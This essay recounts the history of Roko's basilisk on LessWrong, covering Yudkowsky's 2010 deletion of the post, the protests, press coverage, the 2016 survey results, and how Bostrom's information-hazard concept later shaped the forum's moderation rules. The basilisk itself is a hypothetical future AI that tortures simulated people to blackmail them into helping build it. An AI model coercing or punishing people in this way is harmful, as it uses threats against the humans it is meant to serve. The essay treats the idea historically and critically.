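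In 2010 Roko was less willing to dismiss small probabilities. When a commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI, he replied that 10^50 lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives 10^41 lives, which would outweigh any ordinary concern. But the same calculation for the opposing AI would support the opposite conclusion.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a Friendly AI would torture anyone for failing to help it. He later wrote that if he had expected a design to do this, "I would just build a different AI instead", which is much the same as what Roko had recommended.

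### Yudkowsky's comment and the deletion

Yudkowsky's reply to the post included the line "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He then told Roko in capital letters not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might want to blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He wrote that the right policy was to "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail" while accepting trades that benefited both sides. Until someone could prove this formally, he added, it should "just be OBVIOUS" that people shouldn't think about distant blackmailers in such detail.

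Yudkowsky gave two reasons for banning the post. He didn't want it to "give people horrible nightmares", and he didn't want it to give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail people who were foolish enough to think about them in detail. Roko had written that someone at the institute was already having such nightmares. Only the second reason depended on some version of Roko's argument working. When he gave it, Yudkowsky said he doubted that anyone so foolish would know enough for the blackmail to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

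"You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought," Yudkowsky continued. He was disheartened that people could be that clever and still not "KEEP THEIR IDIOT MOUTHS SHUT". He explained to puzzled bystanders that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Yudkowsky believed in the threat. In 2014, however, he said that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong and had feared some unknown variant.

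According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. In the notice that replaced them, he wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also banned all further comments on the subject.

According to RationalWiki, some commenters had complained that Roko had put them in danger by telling them about the AI, but the discussion also included extensive refutations of the argument. Yudkowsky removed the refutations along with the post, so readers whom the post had already frightened lost the best available reassurance.

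A commenter, jimrandomh, had compared the idea to the deadly image in Langford's story. In the following months, members often spoke of "the Forbidden Post". RationalWiki dates the name "Roko's basilisk" to a February 2011 comment by the user cousin_it.

### The protests

Roko deleted all his other posts and comments and left the forum. Some members wanted Yudkowsky to restore the banned post. One defender of the ban argued that if a post raised the chance of a disastrous AI by even a trillionth of a percent, it was almost certainly not worth keeping. A critic replied that nobody could estimate such an effect well enough to know whether it was positive or negative. The critic argued that the deletion also made the community look paranoid, which might hinder its work and so make a disaster more likely, and that without very strong reasoning, people could use such tiny probabilities to justify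 almost anything.

The quarrel broke out again in December 2010 under an unrelated post, *Best career models for doing research?*, whose author wanted advice about working outside a university. One member discovered that their comment about Roko's post had been deleted. The site still displayed it to them, so they had assumed that other people were ignoring it. In the comment, they had asked for a chance to edit it if it went too far. Another member doubted that the site's developers had intended the software to hide deletions like this, but the discovery gave critics reason to suspect that moderators had removed other comments without anyone noticing.

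Roko returned to the same discussion on December 9 under a new name. "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas," he wrote. He still took the danger seriously, and suggested that the chance of harm to himself was something like 1 in 500.

The most extreme protest came from a user called waitingforgodel. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010), he wrote that seven weeks earlier he had promised to raise existential risk by 0.0001 percent whenever anyone censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had since censored a post, and waitingforgodel said he carried out his threat twenty minutes later, at least "to the best of my estimation". He sent emails promoting a law that he expected conservatives to like and that he thought would make an unfriendly AI more likely to arrive before a friendly one. He denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving without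 a seat belt.

A commenter calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive meant about 6,790 expected deaths for one deleted post. Another pointed out that this left out everyone who might otherwise live in the future. Neither estimate meant much, since nobody could know how a few emails would change the odds of human extinction. Yudkowsky didn't give in to the threat. According to waitingforgodel, he thought the only correct response was to ignore it, which was also his advice about AIs that blackmail people.

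The replies to waitingforgodel also show that members had reacted differently to Roko's argument. One hadn't read it and was glad of the ban, reasoning that Yudkowsky knew more about decision theory. Several who had read it wished they hadn't, and one called it "the only information that I know and wish I did not know". Others thought it was silly or said it had done them no harm.

One member's experience suggests that the ban itself hurt people. The member didn't take the post seriously at first, and became severely distressed only after learning of the censorship and concluding that other members must have seen a real danger. The member also blamed existing anxiety and depression, and above all isolation. This is a single anonymous account, but the reaction is understandable, because readers who can't judge an argument may go by how frightened the experts seem.

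### How the story reached the press

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and told readers that the forum's members believed the idea. RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article. Its editors say they wrote it because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea they couldn't discuss on the forum. LessWrong's moderators continued to remove discussions of the basilisk, including many that argued against it, and for several years RationalWiki was the main public source on the subject. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk in an uncensored thread on Reddit.

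On July 17, 2014, the magazine Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" by David Auerbach. He described LessWrong's members as "freaked out" by the basilisk. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought the idea itself was dangerous to people who accepted timeless decision theory, but he didn't claim that Yudkowsky expected the AI to exist. Auerbach said at least some members accepted all the necessary premises, but he didn't say how many.

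The webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment that November and mentioned Roko's basilisk in the hover text. LessWrong's members discussed the strip in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a thread with 234 comments. One joked that the punishment for posting about the basilisk was to live in a universe where half of all posts were about it. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, and several people offered to buy one.

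Many of them thought Yudkowsky was still handling the matter badly. He had responded to the comic on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki, which nobody there had mentioned. Reddit's moderators took down his comment and later restored an edited version. A LessWrong member said Yudkowsky could hardly complain if people learned about the basilisk from a biased source after he had censored the original one. Others asked for a page explaining plainly what members really thought.

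Some also complained that Yudkowsky had banned them from the LessWrong Facebook group without warning after they discussed the Slate article there. He replied that he had removed everyone he saw making stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them. The bans gave another example to people who already associated him with censorship.

The page that members had asked for appeared on LessWrong's wiki in October 2015. Rob Bensinger announced it on October 5 in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), where he wrote that the ban "isn't in effect anymore". RationalWiki dates the end of the ban to that month, but the long, open discussion of the xkcd comic suggests that moderators had mostly stopped enforcing it by November 2014.

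### Bensinger's reply to the critics

Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, objected most to the claim that LessWrong's members believed the argument. Anyone with a few points from other users could publish on the forum, so a post there didn't imply that anyone else agreed with it. Commenters had quickly rejected Roko's main points. Outsiders had inferred from the deletion that members were terrified, and the ban had kept members from correcting them.

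Bensinger also complained that many retellings reversed Roko's argument. Journalists and RationalWiki presented the basilisk as a way to get people to support building an AI, or even to donate. Roko had argued that people should not build this kind of AI, because it would torture them if they did. The same premise could support either conclusion, depending on whether one assumed the AI would be built. Bensinger knew of no case where anyone had used the basilisk to ask for money. He thought other outlets had repeated RationalWiki's description until it looked well established.

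Bensinger is right about Roko's aim, and RationalWiki's own article quotes Roko's wish to replace CEV. But the lottery scheme makes the post more complicated than Bensinger's summary suggests. Roko opposed the design but also advised donors on how to satisfy an AI built that way, so a careless reader could think he was recommending obedience.

Bensinger wrote that if someone might have been able to repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. Some readers of Bensinger's post thought that critics were too quick to conclude that censorship never works, since nobody hears about the cases where it succeeds. One cited a large Reddit forum where a program had deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Roko's post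 was much harder to hide because people had already read it and were arguing about it.

The critics have a better case when they point to the basilisk's premises. RationalWiki concedes that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the basilisk, but says they advocated almost all of its premises. Members who accepted those premises would have had more trouble dismissing the conclusion than outsiders did. Some people close to the institute also believed in the basilisk, or nearly did. RationalWiki quotes Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, who wrote in 2013 that people were "foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He had left by then, so he wasn't speaking for the institute.

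### What the surveys found

LessWrong's regular surveys first included a question about the basilisk in 2016. *2014 Survey Results* covers 1,503 people and many topics, including diet and finger length, but lists no question on it. The organizers of the 2016 survey added a whole section on the basilisk so that nobody could speculate about a single ambiguous answer. Of the 2,077 people who said whether they knew the thought experiment, 73 percent did. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports their opinions of it.

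| Question | Number of answers | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 1,469 | Yes, 5.1%; yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons, 23.1%; no, 71.8% |
| Are thought experiments like it dangerous? | About 1,500 | Yes, at least partly because of decision theory, 13.2%; yes, for social or other reasons only, 33.1%; no, 53.4% |
| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | 1,606 | Yes, 8.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything, 11.8%; no, 79.4% |
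| Are you worrying about it now? | 1,611 | Yes, 1.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything, 3.7%; no, 94.5% |

Probably well under 5 percent of respondents believed in the threat. Counting both kinds of "yes" to the first question, 28 percent thought the argument was correct, but most of them denied that its conclusions applied. Of the 75 who called it correct without qualification, eight had said earlier in the survey that they had only heard of the basilisk and didn't know what it was. Only about 36 of the 75 considered such thought experiments dangerous for reasons of decision theory, although anyone who expected the AI to punish them should presumably think so. Some people also give absurd answers to any survey, and the organizers regretted not including a nonsense question to measure how many.

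Worry was more common than belief and usually brief. Asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people gave a length of time, and 711 of them chose an hour or less. Thirteen had worried for a month or more, four of them for years. Yet only 331 people had said yes to the question about anxiety, perhaps because many respondents counted a few uneasy seconds as worry but not as anxiety.

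The survey also roughly tested the suspicion that MIRI made money from frightened donors. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely to donate to MIRI as other respondents. They gave $6,601, about 5 percent of the total, which matches their share of the answers. People who had worried about the basilisk were also more likely to give. The organizers suspected such people worried about AI in general and would have donated anyway, but admitted their data couldn't separate the two motives.

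These figures describe volunteers who filled in a survey six years after the deletion. Only 13 percent of those asked about their reading read LessWrong regularly, since the survey was aimed at the wider community that had scattered to other blogs. Anyone the basilisk had driven away in 2010 was unlikely to take part. The results are good evidence that few people in that community believed the argument in 2016, but weaker evidence about the people who read Roko's post on the day he published it. The only evidence from that day is the comments, in which some people were frightened and others argued back.

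In written answers, one respondent called the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting" but thought the forum's other writing too useful to throw away. Another complained that its absurdity had stopped people from thinking about more plausible ideas in the same area.

### Later versions of the story

By 2020 the basilisk was mainly a joke at LessWrong's expense. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), an essay by an outsider on Freethought Blogs, described it as a meme for mocking the forum or "tech geeks more broadly". The essay said it was unclear how seriously members had ever taken the idea.

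More recent accounts are often less careful. After Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a critic of the book brought up the basilisk in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. The critic calls it a "belief" that "comes from the website of one of the authors" and quotes a description of Yudkowsky's ban. The argument did appear on that website, but a reader could easily think Yudkowsky held the belief himself.

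In 2025 the New York Times linked the basilisk to Ziz LaSota, the central figure of the Zizians, an offshoot of the rationalist community connected with several killings. The newspaper quoted LaSota's blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. In Roko's version, by contrast, a friendly AI punishes people who do too little to save the world.

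## Did Bostrom's typology guide the deletion?

Yudkowsky could have read Bostrom's typology before he deleted Roko's post in July 2010, because a draft was online at least seven months earlier. But he used none of its terms at the time, and he carried out the deletion in a way Bostrom had warned against. In 2014 he explained his decision as a way of handling "infohazards", though he traced the idea to common sense and science fiction.

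### Was the term available?

The Internet Archive saved draft 1.11 of Bostrom's paper on December 22, 2009. It already contained the definition, the passage on blackmail and the warning about clumsy suppression. Yudkowsky knew Bostrom, so he might also have heard of the paper in conversation.

LessWrong's announcement of the paper came too late to influence the deletion. A very short post titled "Information Hazards" told members that Bostrom had recently put the article on his website. One commenter voted it down because it belonged in the discussion section, which opened only in the autumn of 2010, after the deletion. Another thought they had already read the paper somewhere, perhaps on the Singularity Institute's website. If it had been there, Yudkowsky could easily have found it, but the commenter wasn't sure.

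The phrase "information hazard" had appeared on the forum before that. In mid-July 2010, about ten days before Roko's post, a member called WrongBot argued that some truths are unsafe for human brains. WrongBot avoided research on sex differences in intelligence after seeing intelligent people reluctantly accept such findings and then begin to discriminate. Another member compared this to putting off reading some reports on a paper until a more urgent project was finished. A third wrote that checking email can be "an information hazard at that moment", and that people might need to postpone learning certain truths for decades.

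That comment probably predates Roko's post by a few days. The commenter didn't mention Bostrom or explain the term, but the email example would fit his class of distraction hazards. Many readers disliked WrongBot's advice. One warned that if people hid an unwelcome fact about race and it later came out, racists could complain of a conspiracy of silence. The discussion stayed on the forum, so calling a subject dangerous to know was evidently not enough to get it removed.

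In late 2010 a commenter familiar with the Singularity Institute wrote that Roko's argument had used "garbled versions" of work the commenter had been doing at Bostrom's institute, FHI, and had discussed with Roko. Bostrom's vocabulary could have spread the same way. But when the commenter defended Yudkowsky's motives, they wrote about the expected value of "the info" and didn't call it an information hazard.

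### What people called the danger in 2010

Yudkowsky called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought" in his comment to Roko and mentioned psychological damage in the deletion notice. Another member said they would want a real "Langford Basilisk", such as a joke that made people die laughing, to be removed. Roko himself referred to "the censored knowledge" in *Best career models for doing research?*. He thought the people who held it were right to expect that releasing it would do more harm than good.

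One reader of the original post came close to Bostrom's way of sorting harms. They saw two dangers in the post, one unlikely but extremely bad, the other less damaging but already real, since the post contained evidence of it. The first was presumably the blackmail and the second the nightmares. Other members were vaguer. A critic of the ban noticed that its supporters disagreed about how dangerous the idea was, and suspected that nobody was clear about what the danger was. Bostrom's classes would have been useful here, but the critic didn't mention them.

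On September 10, seven weeks after the deletion, jimrandomh published a post called "Memetic Hazards in Videogames". He was the commenter who had compared Roko's idea to Langford's deadly image. A later member thought "memetic hazard" came from SCP, a collaborative horror-fiction site, so LessWrong may have taken this term from fiction too. LessWrong's page on information hazards now lists the post and an essay Roko wrote in May 2010, but editors added them years later, so the listing doesn't show what either author had in mind.

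### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2014

In 2014, Yudkowsky explained the deletion at length on Reddit. In a passage that Bensinger quotes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had considered it "obvious common sense" not to spread potential information hazards. He called Roko's argument and its possible variants "pure infohazards", meaning that they might harm people who thought about them and could benefit nobody. He wrote that he had deleted the post because the "obvious General Procedure For Handling Things That Might Be Infohazards" was to keep them off the internet. He also appealed to Langford's story, in which, he wrote, the good people try to erase the deadly image from the walls.

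Yudkowsky had adopted the term by 2014, but the change of wording doesn't show what he was thinking in 2010. People often describe old decisions in words they learned later, and by 2014 he was defending himself against years of ridicule. The absence of the term in 2010 is also only weak evidence that Bostrom's typology didn't guide him, because he was shouting at Roko and could have acted on the idea without naming it. Still, he stopped in the same comment to explain himself to readers who might think he was crazy, and citing an Oxford philosopher's paper would have helped him do that.

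Parts of Yudkowsky's later account match what he wrote at the time. In 2014 he said he had dismissed the claims about CEV and reacted to a whole class of similar scenarios. In 2010 he had warned about "distant superintelligences" in general and said people should be "EXTREMELY CONSERVATIVE" about giving them a motive to do evil. The commenter who had worked at FHI also wrote in late 2010 that Yudkowsky's views on the issue were older than Roko's post and not limited to Friendly AI projects that go wrong. So he probably did have a general worry, whatever he called it.

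There is less evidence that he had a general procedure. The same commenter tried for about half an hour to think of another topic with the same features and couldn't. They offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would ban no other topic in the next twenty months, apart from things like spam, threats and illegal activity. So even a well-informed defender of Yudkowsky seems to have regarded the ban as a one-off. Yudkowsky also recalled being "caught flatfooted in surprise", which suggests that he was improvising.

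Yudkowsky's procedure is also hard to derive from Bostrom's draft. Yudkowsky wrote that experts on infohazards should never discuss them, even to explain why one doesn't work, in case someone finds a way to fix it. Bostrom had argued that a commitment to truth requires people to explore how knowledge can do harm and to report openly on what they find. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because someone can publish a catalogue of hazards without revealing a dangerous secret. But anyone who had learned to handle such hazards from Bostrom would probably have wanted more discussion than Yudkowsky allowed.

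### Where the basilisk fits in the typology

Roko's argument closely resembles Bostrom's example of a commitment hazard, in which a blackmail victim is safe until she learns of the threat. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, Roko's AI doesn't exist yet and can't contact its victims, so anyone who explains the threat to them is delivering it for the AI. Yudkowsky accused Roko of roughly this.

The case also fits Bostrom's description of a knowing-too-much hazard, because the AI would choose its victims partly by what they had known. The nightmares would be what he calls a psychological reaction hazard, in which information distresses the person who learns it.

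Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and most people who have examined Roko's argument think it is false. On a strict reading, the typology therefore excludes the distress of some readers, even though that is the best-documented harm in the affair. This doesn't justify leaving the post up, since Bostrom never suggested that the harms of false information were small.

Bostrom's class of ideological hazards may offer a way around the problem. He imagines a man who believes that every word of a scripture is true and does whatever it commands. Unknown to him, it contains an order to drink sea water. If he learns this true fact about the scripture, he will obey the order and harm himself. A LessWrong member who accepted CEV, timeless decision theory and the view that a perfect copy of her would be her might have been in a similar position. Roko could have harmed her by telling her,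 correctly, what her own beliefs implied. But this works only if her beliefs did imply what he said, and even on those assumptions, the AI might do better by bluffing than by punishing anyone.

Yudkowsky answered in 2014 that Roko's version didn't need to be right, because some unknown variant might be. Bostrom's concept of an idea hazard gives this some support, since a flawed argument might be dangerous if it led a capable person to a sound one. Members also hadn't completely settled why the argument failed. One recalled a refutation that depended on distinguishing blackmail from other kinds of bargaining, but didn't know how to make that distinction formally.

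This answer could apply to almost any false argument, because a similar one might be true. To justify a ban, one would normally want some idea of how likely that is. Yudkowsky thought he didn't need an estimate, because even a very small risk is a reason not to publish an idea with no possible benefit. He wrote that the basilisk's probability of being true was "irrelevant".

The post probably had some potential benefit. Roko was criticizing a goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for a superintelligent machine, and a flaw in such a goal would be well worth knowing about. Yudkowsky considered that part of the argument obviously wrong, but readers could have learned something from seeing why.

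Yudkowsky's reasoning works better as advice to Roko before he posted. Roko believed the idea might be dangerous, and he could have raised his objection to CEV privately with little lost. Once people had read the post, deleting it had drawbacks, and Yudkowsky had to weigh them against the chance that a variant of the idea would work, which by his own account was slim.

### The warning about suppression

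Yudkowsky's very public deletion was the kind of clumsy suppression Bostrom had warned about in the draft, where he wrote that secrets have "a special allure". In a later thread about the deletion, one member warned that the thread aroused curiosity, urged everyone to stop reading, and ended with a line in a simple substitution cipher that decodes to "No really stop looking. Curiosity resistance fail." Another participant, who hadn't yet read Roko's post, said they had a backup of it and the rest of the site. In December, waitingforgodel promised in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* a website that would update in real time as LessWrong deleted posts.

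Members did not need Bostrom's typology to see the problem. One asked what good it did to delete a post that anyone could repost elsewhere. Another mentioned Digg, a link-sharing site whose users flooded it in 2007 with an encryption key that its managers were trying to remove. This member thought LessWrong had escaped a similar revolt because people who had read Roko's post agreed that it was dangerous.

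By late 2010 the commenter who had worked at FHI thought the deletion had led more people to read and think about the post. They called the deletion a mistake and said Yudkowsky agreed. Another member understood Yudkowsky's regret more narrowly, as a wish that he had privately persuaded Roko to take the post down. That would have avoided the clumsiness Bostrom had warned about, but Yudkowsky could have regretted what happened without having read the warning.

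In 2015, Bensinger announced a LessWrong wiki article on the affair, which cites Bostrom's paper in drawing a lesson from the deletion. The article quotes Bostrom's advice that the best response is often no response, and it recommends that anyone with a serious information hazard be careful about visibly suppressing it. It adds that the basilisk was an unusual case and may not support strong conclusions.

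Elsewhere, however, the article attributes the ban to "a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards". It also describes Langford's 1988 basilisk as an information hazard, although his story appeared about twenty years before Bostrom's draft. A reader who learned about the affair from this article could easily think that Yudkowsky was applying an established concept when he deleted the post.

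## How did the term enter LessWrong's rules?

LessWrong's wiki got a page on information hazards in June 2012. The forum's written rules got a heading on the topic that December, more than two years after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. Yudkowsky described the rules as a record of what he already did. Bostrom's paper had a clearer effect in 2020, when a moderator cited it to explain why he would leave a post up.

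### The wiki page

LessWrong user Alex Altair created the wiki page on June 14, 2012. He credited the concept to Bostrom, quoted the definition and copied Bostrom's table of classes. He presented information hazards as rare exceptions to the principle that information should be free, but said people should consider them when making policies. He did not propose a rule for the forum.

In April 2020 Ruby, who works on the site, cut the table and wrote a shorter introduction, which warned that too much control over information has its own dangers. Ruby also added an instruction that the page was for discussing the phenomenon, "Not for actual Information Hazards themselves". The page had existed for almost eight years without one, so for most of that time it was purely a reference article. The table returned that October.

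### The deletion policy

Yudkowsky published his deletion policy on the wiki in December 2012. He announced it on the forum as an attempt to "codify the informal rules I've been working by", and warned that he would probably have to delete the announcement soon. The policy opened with a long discussion of free speech and "walled gardens", meaning communities that stay pleasant by keeping some people out. It then listed what moderators might delete, including spam, harassment, personal information, posts by prolific trolls and replies that encouraged the trolls. One heading in the list was "Information Hazards". At the end, Yudkowsky wrote that the policy did not oblige moderators to delete anything.

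Under the heading, Yudkowsky described the Japanese cartoon whose flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital. Bostrom had also used this case, and Yudkowsky may have taken it from him, although newspapers had reported it widely. Yudkowsky added that most of the children had seen the flashes in news reports about the cartoon rather than in the cartoon itself.

Readers doubted this addition. One quoted an account from the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, a group that investigates strange claims. The flashes filled the screen at about 6:51 p.m., and by 7:30 the fire service had counted 618 children taken to hospital. If that count and the total of 685 are both right, about 90 percent of the 685 were in hospital within forty minutes. Television stations replayed the sequence later that evening and made more children ill, but nobody knows how many. The same account blamed many of the cases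 on mass hysteria. Yudkowsky said he would try to remember to edit the passage.

The error mattered because the news reports were the part of the story that best supported a deletion policy. Like a news report, a forum can easily repeat a hazard, though it rarely invents one. Even in the corrected account, some children fell ill because journalists showed them the thing they were reporting on, so the principle still holds, but far fewer cases support it.

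The section also linked to TV Tropes, a website about storytelling devices that many people find hard to stop reading. Bostrom would have called this a distraction hazard. When a reader pointed out the irony, Yudkowsky made the irony more obvious. Another reader followed the link and "eventually" got back to work.

A more serious objection was that the heading didn't cover the forum's most famous case, the basilisk. One reader drew this conclusion from the words "not mental health reasons". Yet in his 2010 deletion notice, Yudkowsky had justified removing Roko's post by the psychological damage it had done. Another member replied that a true basilisk would be more than a risk to mental health, since Roko's argument was supposed to endanger even a rational person who understood it. This member doubted that it did, and thought the ban was preventing an interesting debate about why not.

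Another member pointed out that the policy covered the basilisk anyway, under its eighth item, "Topics we have asked people to stop discussing". That item made most of the others redundant, since moderators could ask people to stop discussing anything. The member rather liked this, because a rule that amounted to "Eliezer says so" was at least clear, and members could accept it without agreeing that Roko's post was dangerous. Yudkowsky therefore didn't need the concept of an information hazard to keep the ban.

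Moderators still used the term. After the science fiction writer Charles Stross discussed the basilisk on his blog in early 2013, a LessWrong member linked to his post. Another member complained and asked people to treat possible infohazards like links to disgusting images. A moderator deleted the comment containing the link and told people not to link to "possible information hazards" without clear warning signs. Someone then posted the link again with a warning that the administrator considered it an information hazard. This rule was milder than the 2010 one because it let readers decide whether to look. It also suggests that the moderators hadn't taken the exclusion of mental health very literally.

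### Was a written policy necessary?

Wei Dai, a respected member, preferred an informal and largely "hands off" approach to moderation. He owned the everything-list, a discussion group with no explicit moderation policy. He blocked spam there, and the occasional post from a newcomer who had misunderstood the subject. He said this had worked without controversy for at least the list's first ten years, after which he stopped paying attention. He didn't expect to persuade Yudkowsky, because he thought their values and personalities differed, and he felt powerless to do anything about it.

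One member took this as some evidence against heavy moderation, and suggested that administrators overrate their own policies as parents overrate their parenting. Another member had spent years on forums that deleted only spam. When people there said something stupid, others told them so, and they either improved or left. Wei Dai's experience shows that light moderation can work, but it might not have worked on LessWrong. A specialized mailing list attracts fewer cranks than a public site, and LessWrong displayed the logos of the organizations behind it, so a bad post could embarrass them.

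Members also disagreed about which kind of moderation would drive good people away. Some believed thoughtful members would leave if they had to dig through many silly comments. Others feared "evaporative cooling", in which the people who disagree most leave first and the rest grow more extreme. One of them said that most mainstream skeptics would consider Yudkowsky himself a crank.

Many readers found the policy ordinary. One suspected that hardly anybody would have objected if the forum had had it from the start. Another thought members had less to fear once they could guess what Yudkowsky would delete. A third asked him to send people their deleted posts, saying it was rude to destroy someone's work. Others replied that authors could still see their deleted comments, and apparently deleted posts, on their own user pages.

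### The rule on violence

Earlier that December, Yudkowsky had proposed a rule on entirely different grounds. A member had written a post about violence against real people and withdrawn it after others objected. Yudkowsky wanted moderators to be free to delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable people or groups. He wanted the rule to also cover breaking any law "actually enforced against middle-class people", such as the law against kidnapping but not the one against marijuana.

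He argued that talking about such violence made it more likely and made LessWrong look bad. He also thought the forum would lose little by deleting discussions of proposed crimes in general, since they would either promote a bad idea or, if the crime were somehow a good idea, ruin it by discussing it on the public internet. Members could still argue about whether utilitarians ought to rob banks and give the money to charity, but not about robbing a specific bank in Missouri that looked like an easy target.

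A member asked whether the rule would apply to a discussion of forcing an AI researcher, by any means necessary, to keep work from the military. Yudkowsky said yes. Critics of the Singularity Institute were already claiming that its ideas should lead to violence against AI researchers, and he didn't want to give them quotations. The first of his two reasons, that talk can make violence more likely, resembles Bostrom's account of attention hazards, but Yudkowsky didn't use Bostrom's typology.

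In the argument that followed, Yudkowsky's main concern was LessWrong's reputation. Members had once discussed whether people should kill themselves and leave their money to charity, and he said the only significant result was that outsiders accused LessWrong of encouraging it. A member replied that they knew someone who had seriously considered it because of that discussion, and that others had talked the person out of it in the short term. This is a secondhand report of a single case, but if it is accurate, it is a much better reason for moderation than embarrassment.

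Some opponents asked what the rule would have covered 50, 100 or 250 years earlier. A defender replied that an abolitionist who stood in the town square shouting his plans to free slaves would have been a fool, and that his friends would have been right to stop him. This is a good answer about plans but, as another member noted, a weaker one about principles, because somebody had to argue in public that freeing slaves by force was acceptable. Yudkowsky's wording applied to both, since it covered "advocating" as well as planning.

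Others thought the rule would defeat its own purpose. Censorship also looks bad, and a special rule against discussing violence suggests that a forum has a problem with violence. A site that deletes some posts may seem to endorse the ones it leaves up. People may also assume that a forbidden argument is stronger than it is, which is close to Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression. The offending post's author had withdrawn it without any rule, though the next author might not do the same.

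One member suggested hiding such threads from newcomers, or making them disappear after a week. Another answered that anyone who can read a page can copy it, and that a secret section would look far more sinister than an open one. A semi-private section of LessWrong for dangerous technical ideas would face the same difficulty.

### Silence and private advice

Moderators can act only after somebody has posted, so a lot depends on what authors choose to post. *The Virtue of Silence* (2013), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, starts with a case from the New York Times. A doctor had learned from a patient's confidential history that he had sent an innocent man to prison, and she wanted to know whether she could ethically tell the police. The newspaper's columnist said she could. The blogger Leah Libresco disagreed, because patients who expect doctors to break confidences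 will hide facts that matter to their treatment, such as drug use.

Alexander thought both of them were ignoring a bigger dilemma. If Libresco is right about what patients will do, printing the columnist's answer is itself dangerous. A doctor who quietly tells the police affects one patient's trust, but when a national newspaper approves of it, every reader learns that a doctor might go to the police.

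Alexander wrote that silence is a hard virtue because nobody sees it. People who practice other virtues get praise, or at least the satisfaction of annoying someone horrible, but for those who stay silent "there's no praise and no attacks". This is especially true on LessWrong, where members earn points only for what they write. Alexander's essay received 136 points there. On April 1, 2023, Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, edited LessWrong's *Virtue of Silence*, a page that collects posts on the theme. It includes a space for the many posts that belong there but that their authors "(wisely)" never wrote.

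Keeping an idea secret is admirable because nobody sees it, but for the same reason nobody can check whether the secrecy was justified. It may have prevented a disaster or hidden a mistake that any reader would have caught. Karnofsky had raised much the same problem with the Singularity Institute in 2011, when its staff cited danger as a reason for having few products to show.

Asking someone privately before posting, or showing a draft to a few readers, avoids part of this problem. The author gets a second opinion, and if the readers are discreet, a dangerous idea does little harm. An author can also overestimate the danger, and a calm reader may persuade him that a frightening idea is harmless.

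Conjecture, an AI safety company, shared its internal infohazard policy with outside readers before publishing it in July 2022. They included Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy. The policy covered matters such as information that might bring AGI sooner. Conjecture wrote that people had written a lot about infohazards but had seldom turned it into a usable policy. One reader thought Conjecture had only half succeeded. The policy listed five kinds of information that it presumed to be hazardous, but otherwise it mostly set out a process and left the decision to project leaders and a coordinator.

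One writer went much further, arguing that almost any idea about AI might be dangerous because making an AI safe is harder than making it powerful, and far more people and money are devoted to making it powerful. Since nobody can easily tell which ideas will help safety and which will help capability, the writer concluded that trusted researchers should discuss AI in private and LessWrong should go back to teaching people how to think. The premise about people and money is plausible, but private discussion would also keep safety ideas from newcomers and from critics whom the trusted researchers don't know or don't like.

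A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted a mentor who complained that biosecurity advocates, who work to prevent engineered pandemics, couldn't fully explain their proposals because they deferred to senior colleagues and feared spreading dangerous information. As a result, they had trouble persuading officials and scientists outside their circle. Private review works best when the author chooses readers who might say no. It can't replace public argument when outsiders have to be convinced.

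### A request to delete a post

In March 2020 a user asked Pace to delete a post because they thought it was an infohazard. The post criticized the coronavirus response of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Pace refused and published his reasons in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

He first wrote that calling something an infohazard means only that it can do damage, and that people often publish damaging information for good reasons. For example, he sometimes put his home address on public Facebook events so that his friends could find him, although this also helped burglars. He also counted arguments with false conclusions as infohazards, whereas Bostrom's definition covers only true information.

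Pace knew of only two kinds of information that people working on catastrophic biological risks agreed should be suppressed: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions of people, and weaknesses in a system that adversaries could currently attack. If someone posted a pathogen design on LessWrong, he would move it back into the author's private drafts, talk to the author and introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. If the author didn't care about the danger, he would keep the post off the site. He couldn't stop anyone from publishing elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks high in search engines and he didn't want the site to bring the post more readers.

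This procedure is far better than what happened to Roko. The post disappears quickly, nobody shouts at the author, and readers may never notice it is missing. Moderators would also have a chance to learn that they were wrong.

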